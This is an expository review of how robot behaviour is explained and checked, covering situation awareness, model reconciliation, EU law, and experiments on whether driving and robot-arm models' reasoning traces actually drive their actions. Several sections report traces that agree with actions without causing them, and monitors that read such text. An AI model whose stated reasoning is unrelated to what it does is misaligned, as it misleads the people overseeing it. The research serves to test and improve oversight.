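Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and colleagues imagined an accident involving an elderly woman who lives at home with a robot that should call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor while the robot wanders about. Her family wants to know whether the robot caused the fall, whether it made matters worse, and why it didn't call anyone. The team planned to stage accidents of this kind, with volunteers as victims and witnesses, so that investigators could practise working from interviews and the robot's own records.

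Interviews alone would not answer the family's questions, because a witness can describe where the robot was but not what it had detected. Winfield's group therefore proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, which continuously stores what the robot senses and does. If a patient at El Carme fell and no phone vibrated, an investigator would need to know whether the robot was in the room, whether the pose detector found the patient's hips and shoulders, what height it calculated for them, and whether the alert left the robot. A failure at each of these steps would need a different repair, and the robot has to record all of them before anyone knows there will be an accident.

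In Kenny's cyclist example, the team used records of this kind to trace the near misses to the planner, comparing what the sensors had detected with the paths the planner had chosen. Video alone would have shown only a car stopping safely, so the team would have had nothing to investigate.

In ordinary life, too, people who weren't present ask what a robot did. In the household study, 36% of questions about written reports asked for details of the robot's actions, compared with 16% of questions about videos. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a robot can answer these questions truthfully only if it keeps suitable logs. Without them, a language model answering for the robot may make something up, which would be worse for an investigator than no answer.

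### Three levels of situation awareness

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the term situation awareness for three levels of understanding: perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means, and predicting what will happen next. They first applied it to pilots whose cockpits were becoming automated. The term is more precise than saying that a nurse must understand the robot, which is too vague to test.

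*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) applies the three levels of situation awareness to explanations. At level 1, people learn from an explanation what the system did or is doing. At level 2, they learn why, and how the action serves the system's goals. At level 3, they learn what the system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, or what would have to change for it to act differently.

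In one example, a rover is exploring another planet. An engineer who looks after its health might need to know how much battery is left (level 1), how much power the drive to the next stop takes (level 2), and whether the rover can get there and still do its scientific work (level 3). A scientist needs to know how the rover has classified a rock, which features led to that classification, and whether it would change in different light. Neither person would gain much from the other's explanations, and too much information can distract people from their work. To find out what each person needs, researchers list the person's goals, the decisions those goals involve, and the information each decision requires.

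For the El Carme robot, the list might look like this:

| Person | What is it doing? | Why? | What will it do, or what would it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What did the path search find at this doorway? | Which obstacle blocked the path? | At which doorways will it give false alerts? |
| Nurse | Which room is the alert about? | What makes the robot treat a door as closed? | Would a trolley set off the same alert? |
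| Visitor | Is it coming towards me? | Why has it stopped here? | Will it wait if I walk past? |
| Investigator | Where was it when the patient fell? | Why did it send no alert? | Would it miss the next fall too? |

Every question in the table has a right answer, so each can also serve as a test item. A good score at one level is weak evidence of a good score at the others. Kenny and colleagues showed 100 people recordings of real drives in Las Vegas, paused them, and asked what the car was taking in, why it was acting as it was, and what it would do if something changed. One group saw the network's named situations, and the other saw readings of the car's motion. When the car did something surprising, the first group did better by 1.29 standard deviations for perception, 1.00 for comprehension and 0.61 for prediction. When the car did nothing surprising, the explanations made no reliable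 difference.

The gain in perception was large partly because the screen displayed something close to the answer. The smaller gain in prediction matters more, since drivers use predictions to decide whether to brake. A study that asked only the perception question would have made the explanations look twice as useful for that decision as they were.

The levels can also show what an explanation leaves out. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) adapts Sanneman and Shah's levels to people inside and outside a self-driving car. Its proposed displays present the car's chosen action and the reason for it, which covers levels 1 and 2. They leave out level 3, which would include what the car will do if the scene changes. Someone waiting to cross the road needs level 3 most, because stepping off the kerb changes the scene.

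### Explanations that correct a person's model

The levels help researchers decide what an explanation should be about, but not how much it should contain. For robots that plan with an explicit model of the world, a mathematical method called model reconciliation addresses how much to include. It treats an explanation as the smallest change to a person's model that makes the robot's plan look sensible.

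*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) defines this with two models. The robot plans with its own model, R, and the person has a version of that model, H, which may be out of date. A plan's cost, measured for instance in minutes, depends on the model used to calculate it. The robot chooses π*, the plan with the lowest cost under R. The person is puzzled if another plan has a lower cost under H, or if H makes π* look impossible. An explanation is a set of changes to H. It is complete if π* has the lowest cost under the changed H, and minimal if no smaller set would achieve that.

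Suppose a robot is searching a collapsed building while a commander outside follows its progress on an old map. The map shows a survivor's room four minutes away by the north corridor and ten minutes away by the east corridor, with a solid wall to the south. The robot has discovered that rubble blocks the north corridor, the south wall has fallen and opened a seven-minute route, and two doors in the west wing have jammed. When the robot heads south, the commander's map shows it about to drive into a wall.

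The robot could report all four changes, but the jammed doors don't affect this trip. If it reported only that the south wall has fallen, which makes its route possible, the commander would wonder why it was taking seven minutes when the trip takes four by the north corridor. If it also reports the rubble, the southern route becomes the best one on the commander's map too. Neither fact is enough alone, so the two together are the minimal complete explanation.

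The robot could instead take the east corridor and report only the rubble. This takes three minutes longer, but one fact is then enough to make the plan look sensible. The plans in the 2018 study had the same trade-off. On average, the plans that were best for the robot had a plan cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 changes to explain. Compromise plans had a plan cost of 8.5 and needed one change, while plans that already matched the person's map had a plan cost of 16 and needed no explanation.

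Chakraborti and colleagues first asked whether people explain plans in this way. In a mock search-and-rescue task, 22 participants took the robot's part and marked corrections on a teammate's faulty map. Most of those told only to show that the plan was correct and the best available gave every correction. Most of those also told to use as little information as possible gave minimal complete explanations. Participants were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added notes comparing the efficiency of other routes.

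In a second study, 27 participants played the commander. Each saw 12 maps, each with a plan, and judged whether the plan was the best possible or merely workable. Participants earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost five for requesting an explanation. The researchers report that participants who requested one were "overwhelmingly" able to judge correctly.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because whenever the robot gave a full or minimal explanation, the right answer was "the best possible", so a participant who just trusted the robot would have scored perfectly. Partial explanations, like the one that mentions only the fallen wall, provide better evidence. On several maps, these showed that the plan would work but not that it was the best possible, and participants still tended to judge correctly. The scores also cover only people who asked for an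 explanation, so there is no unaided group to compare them with.

Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was the best one on their own map. The researchers attributed this to the points system, which rewarded caution, and to the effort of working out the best route. A commander who can't easily find the shortest path on a map may need more than the minimal explanation, which assumes that the commander plans perfectly.

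In model reconciliation, a minimal explanation can also stop working when the robot gives another one later. Suppose the collapse had opened a shortcut off the east corridor but blocked the shortcut farther along. Neither fact matters to the first trip, so the robot mentions neither. If it later mentions the shortcut while explaining another trip, the commander may ask why the robot didn't take it the first time.

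The robot also needs a model of what the person believes. This is easier to get from a commander's map than from a nurse, whose idea of how the robot detects doors isn't written down until somebody asks. The method also needs an explicit model on the robot's side, which a vision-language-action model doesn't have. Finally, the explanation shows that the plan makes sense under the robot's model, which may be wrong. If the robot mistook a shadow for a gap in the south wall, a successful explanation would give the commander the same false belief.

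### What the law and standards require

Some of these groups have, or will soon have, a legal claim to information about a robot. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Article 14 requires makers to enable the people who supervise such a system to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Most of these requirements concern when the system will fail.

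Neither applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the AI Act and postponed the high-risk rules. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for certain uses in areas such as employment and law enforcement. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.

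Even then, these articles will not apply directly to many robots. The amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where the high-risk rules do not apply directly, because applying both the AI Act and machinery law to the same machine might create overlaps, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* notes. The European Commission may write AI safety requirements under machinery law instead. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should not in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

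The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a machinery law due to apply from January 2027, contains the legal duty that comes closest to explaining a robot's reasoning. Its ergonomics rules require a machine that has some autonomy and "self-evolving" behaviour to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, including "what it is going to do and why". The machine does not have to indicate when it is likely to fail. The duty may not cover a robot like the one at El Carme, whose door rule is fixed and written by hand. It also protects only operators, meaning the people who install, run, maintain, clean or move the machine, so it does not cover a visitor in the corridor. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to tell people who interact with an AI system that it is one, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

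None of these provisions requires a manufacturer to test whether anyone understands the robot. Article 14 refers to enabling supervisors, and the machinery rule refers to communicating comprehensibly. A manufacturer could use a test with operators as evidence of either, but could also try to rely on a well-written manual. The AI Act's separate duty to support staff knowledge of AI is looser still because, as Mondaq notes, the amended version requires no specific outcome. Organisations that use high-risk systems will have stricter duties on competence and training. The technical standards for complying with the high-risk rules are unfinished and could still include tests with people.

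IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard drafted by a group that Winfield led at the engineering association IEEE, has separate transparency scales, from 0 to 5, for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses. At level 3 for users, a person can ask why the system has just done something and get an immediate answer. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in a given situation. The standard sets no minimum, so a manufacturer or buyer has to decide which level a robot should reach.

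The levels describe what the system provides, which an assessor can check by examining the robot and its documents. The "explain me more" button at El Carme gives nurses the reason for an alert when they ask, so it would probably count towards level 3 for users, even if every nurse on the ward had failed the quiz.

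## Checking that the robot's explanation matches what drives its actions

Suppose the sentence shown by the "explain me more" button at El Carme was wrong, and the researchers had based their quiz's answer key on it. Nurses who learned the false rule would get full marks, and the researchers would report excellent understanding.

A test on people can reveal this mistake only if its right answers come from the robot's behaviour. Researchers therefore need to check the explanation before they recruit anyone, and for a robot with explicit rules this can be quick. At El Carme, they could put a row of chairs across an open doorway and send the robot past. The phones should vibrate if the robot relies on a path search and stay quiet if it looks for a door.

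Vision-language-action models are harder to check because nobody can look up the rule that determines their actions. When such a model writes a reasoning trace, that trace is usually the explanation people see, and experiments are needed to test whether it is related to the robot's movements.

### Reasoning that improves a robot without explaining it

Roboticists first added reasoning traces mainly to make robots perform better. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm's policy to write a plan, the current sub-task, the direction of the next move, and the positions of its gripper and nearby objects before each action. Over 314 trials with a real arm, the policy succeeded 28 percentage points more often than the same model trained without traces.

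The traces also seemed to explain failures. When the arm reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, the trace showed that the policy had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues cautioned that reading traces was not a "bullet-proof" method, because a policy could write one plan and carry out another. However, they found that traces and actions often correlated strongly.

In Foutter and colleagues' terms, the 28-point gain showed that the reasoning was functional, but not that it was faithful. Some of the same researchers later studied the source of the gain in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025). They trained a policy on examples with reasoning traces, some of which had the traces removed, then ran it without letting it write any. On a simulated benchmark it succeeded 89.4% of the time, against 90.8% for a policy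 that wrote a full trace before every action. Most of the benefit there came from learning to produce traces, which probably taught the network to attend to useful features of the scene. On that benchmark, the robot could do almost as well without writing the traces a person would read.

Writing the trace still helped on real arms with much more varied tasks. Without it, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. So the trace may affect the robot's actions somewhat in one setting and very little in another, even with the same training method.

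Faithful reasoning can also be wrong. If the arm reached for the hammer because the robot had mistaken it for a screwdriver, a trace that identifies it as a screwdriver accurately reports the mistake, which is what a developer needs. Comparing a trace with the scene in front of the robot shows whether the trace is correct, but not whether it reflects how the robot chose its action. Several of the experiments below measure correctness but are easy to misread as measuring faithfulness.

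### The intervention test

Removing a robot's reasoning trace shows whether the robot needs it. To test whether the robot follows the trace when it is there, researchers have to change what the trace means and see whether the action changes too. Earlier tests of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a network supposedly relied on, took a similar approach. Researchers scrambled the network's learned weights and checked whether the map changed. Some popular kinds of map hardly changed, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned, however helpful people found them.

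To test a driving model like the one that Foutter and colleagues trained, researchers record one moment of driving, including the camera images, the car's recent motion, the model's reasoning trace and its planned path. They replace one step of the trace, for instance changing the command from "lane keeping" to "turn right". The model then regenerates any later steps and plans the path again, with the images and everything else held fixed. If the trace drives the action, the new path bends to the right.

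Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness with a formula that describes this test. Call the image o, the scene description z₁, the justification z₂, the command z₃ and the action a. If researchers overwrite the justification with a substitute z₂′, a faithful car satisfies

p(a | do(z₂ = z₂′), o, z₁) = the average of p(a | z₃) over the commands z₃ that the car writes after z₂′.

The left side is the chance of each manoeuvre when someone overwrites the justification but leaves the image and scene description unchanged. The right side is the chance of each manoeuvre given only the final command, averaged over the commands the substitute justification leads to. The two sides match only if the image cannot influence the action except through the text.

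The "do" means changing a step rather than only observing it. The car mostly gives justifications such as "the lane is clear" on clear roads, where it would drive straight anyway. The text and the action would therefore agree across thousands of examples even if the text had no effect on the action.

In the fallen-tree example, suppose researchers keep the tree in the image but replace the car's justification with "the lane ahead is clear". The car then writes "keep lane" in 90% of runs and "change lanes" in 10%. If its written reasoning drives its actions, it should change lanes in 10% of runs and drive at the tree in the other 90%. If it changes lanes in 95% of runs, it is steering by the image, and its original sentence about the tree was not the reason it moved over.

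The formula is too strict if taken literally. A two-word command doesn't describe how the road curves, so a car also needs its cameras to stay on the road. In practice, researchers use a weaker test, checking whether changing the meaning of the text moves the action in the direction the new text describes.

Even this needs comparisons, because a neural network may react to any change in its input. Most of the following edits appear in at least one of two papers, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) and *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The examples apply these edits to the fallen tree.

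| Edit | Example | Result if the text drives the car |
|---|---|---|
| Put the car's own trace back unchanged | "A tree blocks our lane, so change lanes" | The same path |
| Reword it | "Move over, because a tree is in the way" | Nearly the same path |
| Reverse the decision | "The lane is clear, so keep going" | The car stays in its lane |
| Swap in filler or shuffle the words | A row of full stops | No consistent move in the direction the original text described |
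| Blank the cameras | No image at all | A large change, which gives a scale for the others |
| Remove the object from the image | The road without the tree | A new trace that leaves out the tree, and a car that keeps its lane |

The first edit puts the robot's trace back unchanged, so that researchers can check their own software. When Nguyen and colleagues did this for each car, the predicted path stayed exactly the same in all 24 experiments, so inserting text could not have caused the later differences. Manalu and colleagues subtract the effect of rewording from the effect of every other edit, which leaves the part due to meaning.

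Manalu and colleagues dropped one model from their study because its path planner never receives the reasoning text. A diagram of the software can therefore show, without an experiment, that a model's explanation does not drive its actions, though it cannot confirm that it does.

### Why a matching trace is not enough

Editing traces takes a lot of work, and Foutter and colleagues consider it generally impractical as a training objective. They instead check trace consistency, which requires only the traces the car writes by itself. A trace is consistent only if it passes five checks: the description fits the image, the justification fits the description, the command fits the justification, the path fits the command, and the path fits the justification.

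A car that really decides through its text will pass a consistency check, provided that the judge makes no mistakes, because each step comes from the one before. Consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness, but it isn't sufficient, because a car could work out its path from the images alone and write an explanation to fit. Similarly, a passenger describing a drive aloud can be right nearly every time without influencing the driver, who would ignore a "turn left" said for no reason.

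Nguyen and colleagues at Uber found similar behavior in a driving simulator, where they compared what three models wrote about speed with what the cars then did. A model called ORION did best, with its text and actions agreeing between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard. Anyone judging by consistency alone would have picked ORION's explanations.

The researchers then took a trace that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. The trace shortened the distance the car planned to cover over the next three seconds at 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average, so the text did affect the car. But the same words in random order shortened it at 81.4% of steps, by 0.43 metres on average. Replacing the whole trace with the word "depicts", repeated, had nearly twice the effect. An instruction to accelerate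 made the car brake. ORION's text and driving agreed because both responded to the same images, and the meaning of the text contributed little to that agreement.

Manalu and colleagues found the same pattern in another model, AutoVLA. When its trace mentioned going left or right, the planned path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. But this agreement is weak evidence that the trace drives the path. Replacing the trace's decision with one from a different scene moved the path only 0.01 metres more than rewording it did, while blanking the cameras moved the path 2.4 metres. AutoVLA and ORION needed some text in the trace, but its content mattered much less. Across the two models, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had on average about 16% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while changing its meaning had about 3%.

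A low consistency score can also be misleading. The actions of Alpamayo 1.5, one of Nvidia's driving models, matched its text only 13% of the time as it approached a stopped car in its lane. According to Nguyen and colleagues, these models begin to slow early and are already moving slowly while the text still contains an instruction to slow down. A passenger watching the screen would see an odd delay, but the text may still have caused the braking.

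Foutter and colleagues nevertheless use consistency as a training signal. They trained a second model to spot inconsistencies in a trace and rewarded the driving model for avoiding them. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where the model had not trained, 61.4% of its traces passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% when training rewarded only an accurate path, but its paths were about 4% less accurate. Google's Gemini model both scored these traces and labelled the examples used to train the second model, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. On a sample of 100 traces, however, Gemini's judgements matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check.

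The team also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes to see whether the car would change both its trace and its path. Foutter and colleagues report a success rate 1.6 times that of Alpamayo 1.5, but the rates were 7.6% and 4.6%, or about five scenes against three, which is too few to show much of a difference. The clearer finding is that every model in the comparison failed to respond properly in more than nine scenes out of ten.

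### A car that follows its text

Alpamayo 1.5 reacted very differently from ORION when Nguyen and colleagues changed its text. On an empty road, inserting a sentence about a stopped car ahead shortened the distance it planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.39 metres, while an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Over a 5.9-second drive, the sentence about the stopped car reduced its progress by a total of 20 metres. On another route, Alpamayo kept writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there and got stuck in all four attempts. When the researchers replaced its text with the instruction to accelerate, it finished all four.

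Nvidia gave Alpamayo 1.5 extra training to make its text and actions agree. It reacted three to five times as strongly as an earlier version, Alpamayo R1, to the same kinds of edits. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra training, although the newer model also has a stronger underlying network and was trained on more data.

A car that follows its reasoning text also acts on the errors in that text. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in the simulated road and inserted "road is clear, accelerate" at every step. Without the false text, Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped for these obstacles. With it, the model hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in all four trials and one standing in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The text made no difference when a stopped car filled the lane, because the obstacle was obvious enough in the images. Bad text doesn't affect a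 car like ORION, but ORION's text can't explain what it does. The researchers see this as a trade-off that neither design avoids.

These results probably exaggerate the influence of the text, because Nvidia trained Alpamayo on real roads and the simulator's images would have been unlike its training data. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings in the model's input format. Changing the meaning of the text still changed the model's path, but by at most about 19% as much as blanking the cameras did.

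Manalu and colleagues also found a problem that editing the trace would not have revealed. They took every scene in which Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would move left or right and, without changing the trace, checked which side the planned path ended on. The side matched the stated direction in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly below chance. The measure may explain part of this, because a car that nudges right in a lane that bends left still ends up on the left. But on a typical drive, the paths after "left" and the paths after "right" ended within a centimetre of each other, so the word gave a passenger almost no information about where the car would go.

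The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Nguyen and colleagues tested speed and the chance-level result concerns direction. Anyone planning to show people the traces should probably check each kind of statement the questions will cover separately. A participant who uses Alpamayo's text to predict braking may be right for the right reason, but one who uses it to predict a move to the left is guessing.

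Removing objects from the images also gave mixed results. Manalu and colleagues ran the fallen-tree test on real footage, using three models. They erased more than 400 objects that the cars' traces had named as important, along with the objects' shadows and reflections. The new traces never mentioned the missing object, which suggests that they were based on what the cameras showed. But the new paths didn't always follow the new traces. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left for a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed roughly the same.

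### Does better reasoning make a better robot?

If a robot acts on its reasoning, correcting the reasoning should improve its actions. Foutter and colleagues looked for this connection in two versions of Alpamayo, from before and after a round of training that rewards good driving. For 200 driving samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different reasoning and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers then compared how close each version's planned path came to the one a human driver had taken.

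The later version's side-to-side position improved most reliably when the annotator also judged its reasoning to be better. But its paths also improved in cases where neither version's reasoning fitted the scene, and in some where the annotator preferred the earlier version's reasoning. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, which seems fair given one annotator and 200 samples split into small groups. Their comparison is also only a correlation, so even a strong link would not have shown that the reasoning text caused the better driving.

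*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, 2026) tested 13 models on causal questions about traffic scenes, and four scored below chance. The models' scores did not correlate significantly with how accurately they planned their paths. A model that answers questions about a pedestrian well may therefore still plan badly around one, so questioning a robot is a poor substitute for testing how it acts.

The most direct evidence comes from correcting the robot's reasoning trace. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to estimate, from the camera images and the unfinished trace, whether the finished trace would be correct. When the estimate was low, the network steered the choice of the next words. The researchers left the robot's policy unchanged, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the text.

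On Alpamayo 1.5, this raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67%. The model also produced more than twice as many statements about braking, and the car slowed down more after them. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' finding that text about speed affects how Alpamayo 1.5 drives.

The safety result is weaker than the 30.4% drop in collisions suggests, because that drop, from 46 to 32, covers only the difficult drives, in which the uncorrected car strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route. Over all 888 drives, collisions fell from about 144 to 136, which is not a significant difference. By subtraction, collisions on the other 588 drives rose slightly, from about 98 to 104. The researchers also tried a simpler method, which wrote four traces and kept the best. It raised correctness to 85.9%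 but left collisions on the difficult drives unchanged.

An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, marked a trace correct if its claims fitted the images and the manoeuvre suited the scene. Karnik and colleagues dropped traces that the judge couldn't settle. An AI judge also labelled the examples used to train the correcting network, so the network may have learned to produce what the judge accepts as well as to describe the road. When a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rescored 100 of the scenes, correction still raised correctness, from 67.8% to 79.5%, but this judge was stricter and the gain was smaller. Neither judge assessed faithfulness, which is a separate question because a trace can be entirely right about the road and have no effect on the driving.

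In the same study, a robot arm's policy, DeepThinkVLA, writes whether it is holding an object and what it will do next. Correcting this text raised the accuracy of its statements about its grip from 69.3% to 90.2%, and of its chosen actions from 68.8% to 85.9%. Task success over 1,509 simulated attempts was almost unchanged, at 78.86% before correction and 78.26% after. The corrections changed the outcome of 145 attempts, 68 from failure to success and 77 from success to failure.

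When the uncorrected policy wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper made the matching movement in the next burst of action only 9.0% of the time. It made the opposite movement 14.9% of the time and otherwise hardly moved. Some of this stillness does not indicate a mismatch, since the policy may write "grasp the pot" while the arm is still reaching for it. The opposite movements are harder to explain. After the policy wrote that it would let go, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

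Karnik and colleagues then ran an intervention test, changing or removing the arm's text on the same 100 tasks. The arm succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with fully correct text, 90% with gibberish, and 91% with no text. Reversing its stated actions, so that "grasp" became "release", also gave 91%. None of these differences is statistically significant, though a test of 100 tasks could miss a real effect of up to about ten points. Still, this arm's trace would be the wrong thing for an operator to watch when deciding when to step in, even after the correction had made it more accurate.

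### Choosing actions that fit the text

Researchers can also keep the robot's written plan and change its action. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated robot arm that usually planned well but carried out its plans badly. On familiar tasks its written plans were always right, and most failures came from the movements that followed. For example, it might write that it would pick up the soup but grasp the cream cheese instead.

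One method has the robot's policy propose ten sequences of movements for each step of its written plan. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence, and a vision-language model, GPT-4o, checks whether that result matches the written step. The robot carries out the first sequence that matches. On new combinations of familiar tasks, this raised success by up to 15% over earlier methods. When the researchers changed the background and camera position, the method succeeded 45% of the time, at least 17 percentage points more than the next best method.

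Wu and colleagues call the gap between plan and result a lack of faithfulness, but Foutter and colleagues use the word differently. Wu and colleagues ask whether the robot does what it wrote, not whether the writing caused the action. Knowing that the robot does what it wrote may be enough for someone who only needs to know what it will do next. The checking step also gives the text some influence, since a different plan would lead the checker to pick different movements if one of the ten proposals fitted it.

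The method depends on good predictions of what each sequence would do. The team tested it only in simulation, where a copy of the test environment could show this precisely. A real kitchen has no such copy, so the researchers suggest using a learned model of the world or a digital replica instead. The robot can also do no better than its best proposal, and GPT-4o sometimes misjudged fine contact between the gripper and an object.

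### Reasoning that nobody can read

Some researchers are moving away from written reasoning. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is too coarse for controlling a robot. A step such as "first complete subtask 1" covers many bursts of movement and does little to help choose the next one, and words describe exact shapes and motions poorly. Their policy reasons in lists of numbers that it never turns into text. Compared with π0.5, a leading policy without this kind of reasoning, it raised average success on subtasks by 40.4% on one real robot and 26.3% on another.

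The paper aims to make this hidden reasoning verifiable, meaning that a second copy of the model can use the numbers to predict good actions. That is a sensible test of whether the numbers contain something useful, but it doesn't involve people.

If a robot's reasoning is hidden, a person can't correct the robot by correcting its text. In the 2024 work by Zawalski and colleagues, a person could interrupt the arm once with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner", and ChatGPT would rewrite the reasoning trace to match. This raised success by 48% on the hardest tasks, where the arm had succeeded only 32% of the time. Policies without a trace gained less from the same remarks. Hidden reasoning also rules out monitors that read the text as the robot writes it, like the one Karnik and colleagues built.

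*Thinking in Text and Images* (2026) takes the opposite approach, with a policy that writes out its whole plan in words and pictures before it moves. Its simulated experiments suggest this makes the robot easier to control than leaving the plan in the network's internal activity. But the robot takes about ten seconds to write the plan, and the method assumes that nothing in the workspace will change afterwards. If somebody moves a cup, people could be reading an explanation that is no longer accurate.

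The intervention test also becomes much less informative. Researchers can still change the hidden numbers and see whether the robot moves differently, but they can't easily tell what the new numbers mean, so they can't predict how the robot should move. A change in the action would show that the numbers affect it, but not what they represent.

How much people would lose if a robot's written reasoning were replaced with hidden numbers depends on whether the text was faithful. ORION's passengers would lose very little, and they would no longer get a misleading account of the drive. Replacing Alpamayo's trace would remove some real information about braking.

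Researchers can still run the fallen-tree test on a robot with hidden reasoning, because the test needs only an image with the tree and an image without it. Anyone explaining such a robot to its users will have to rely on tests like this one, changing the scene one feature at a time and recording what the robot does. Users would then get a short statement about behaviour rather than a reasoning trace, much like the El Carme door rule, which anyone can check with a row of chairs.

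## Testing whether people can predict the robot or name its goal

Researchers could also use the row of chairs that tests El Carme's door rule to test whether the nurses understand it. They could show the nurses a photograph of chairs across an open doorway and ask whether the robot will send an alert. A nurse who knows about the path search should say yes, and the researchers can check the answer by sending the robot past the chairs.

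Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers often call an explanation successful based on ratings alone, and would rather measure what people can do with it. They write mainly about agents (programs that choose actions) trained by reinforcement learning. Their running example is a simple computer game in which an agent controls a soldier who protects a villager from skeletons.

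### Four questions with right answers

Most tests so far have measured whether people can predict the agent's next action. Researchers pause the game, show the explanation and let the person choose north, south, east, west or attack. To find the right answer, they only have to run the agent's policy from that position. This kind of test suits operators, who have to react within seconds. But an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, and someone who correctly predicts one step north may have no idea where the agent is going.

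Next-action questions can also be too easy or too hard. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, asked people to predict which of the available directions Pacman would take. A person who guesses will be right half the time in a corridor, which offers two directions, and a quarter of the time at a crossroads, which offers four.

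In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) had 86 people predict where an agent would play on a board with 36 squares. A random guess is right one time in 36. When nearly everyone is wrong, marking predictions only as right or wrong can't separate people who almost understand the agent from people who don't understand it at all. The researchers therefore give partial credit based on the agent's own evaluation of each square, so picking its second choice scores higher than picking the square it rated worst. This method requires an agent that scores all its options, which a policy that outputs movements directly may not do.

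To test whether people can identify an agent's goal, researchers train several agents in the same game with different rewards and ask people to match an agent with its goal. The right answer is the reward used in training. This test suits developers, who need to know whether training taught the agent what they intended. It also covers behaviour over a much longer period than one move. Persiani and Hellström asked a similar question in their warehouse study.

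However, training and describing several agents takes work, and the options must be different enough to tell apart. The answer key also assumes that each agent learned what its reward was meant to teach. If an agent trained badly and behaves as though it had another goal, a person who describes its behaviour accurately will be marked wrong.

A third question is what the agent will try to do over its next few steps, which falls between a single move and the final goal. The soldier, for example, might try to cross the nearest bridge. This is often what a developer most wants to know about a long task, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal. Researchers may have to label the situations by hand, in which case people's answers are scored against the researchers' interpretation.

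Researchers can check people's answers more easily when a robot runs explicit software. The El Carme robot's state machine records which mode it is in, so they can look up the correct answer. A vision-language-action model's reasoning trace may state a sub-goal that the robot isn't pursuing. For example, the robot arm often closed its gripper after writing that it would let go, so researchers who relied on its trace would often score answers against the wrong sub-goal.

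Finally, researchers can ask people what would have to change for the agent to act differently. They might offer a list of changes, such as removing the nearest skeleton or moving the villager three squares closer, and run the policy on each to see which one alters the action. This question suits accident investigators and anyone else who needs to know when a robot will fail. The answers are easy to mark unless the question asks for the smallest change that would work, which can take a lot of computing to find. With a real robot, somebody also has to set up each changed scene, as with the chairs.

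### When the explanation contains the answer

People can pass any of these tests without understanding the robot if the explanation states the answer. If it says that the soldier will move north, asking people to predict the next action is pointless. Asking what would change the agent's decision is also pointless if the explanation already describes that.

Alabdulkarim and Riedl (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to predict whether an agent would go up or down. One explanation they compared gave the average reward the agent expected from each route, such as 9.84 for up and 9.66 for down. Anyone shown these figures for the move they were predicting could pick the larger number without knowing why that route was better.

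In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people which rewards an agent preferred in Pacman and in a driving game. Bars that split the agent's expected reward into its sources improved people's answers in both games, but adding video highlights of the agent's play did not improve them further overall. One participant said the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills". The graph is useful to a developer who wants to know the agent's preferences, but this remark is weaker evidence that the participant could predict what the agent would do in a new position.

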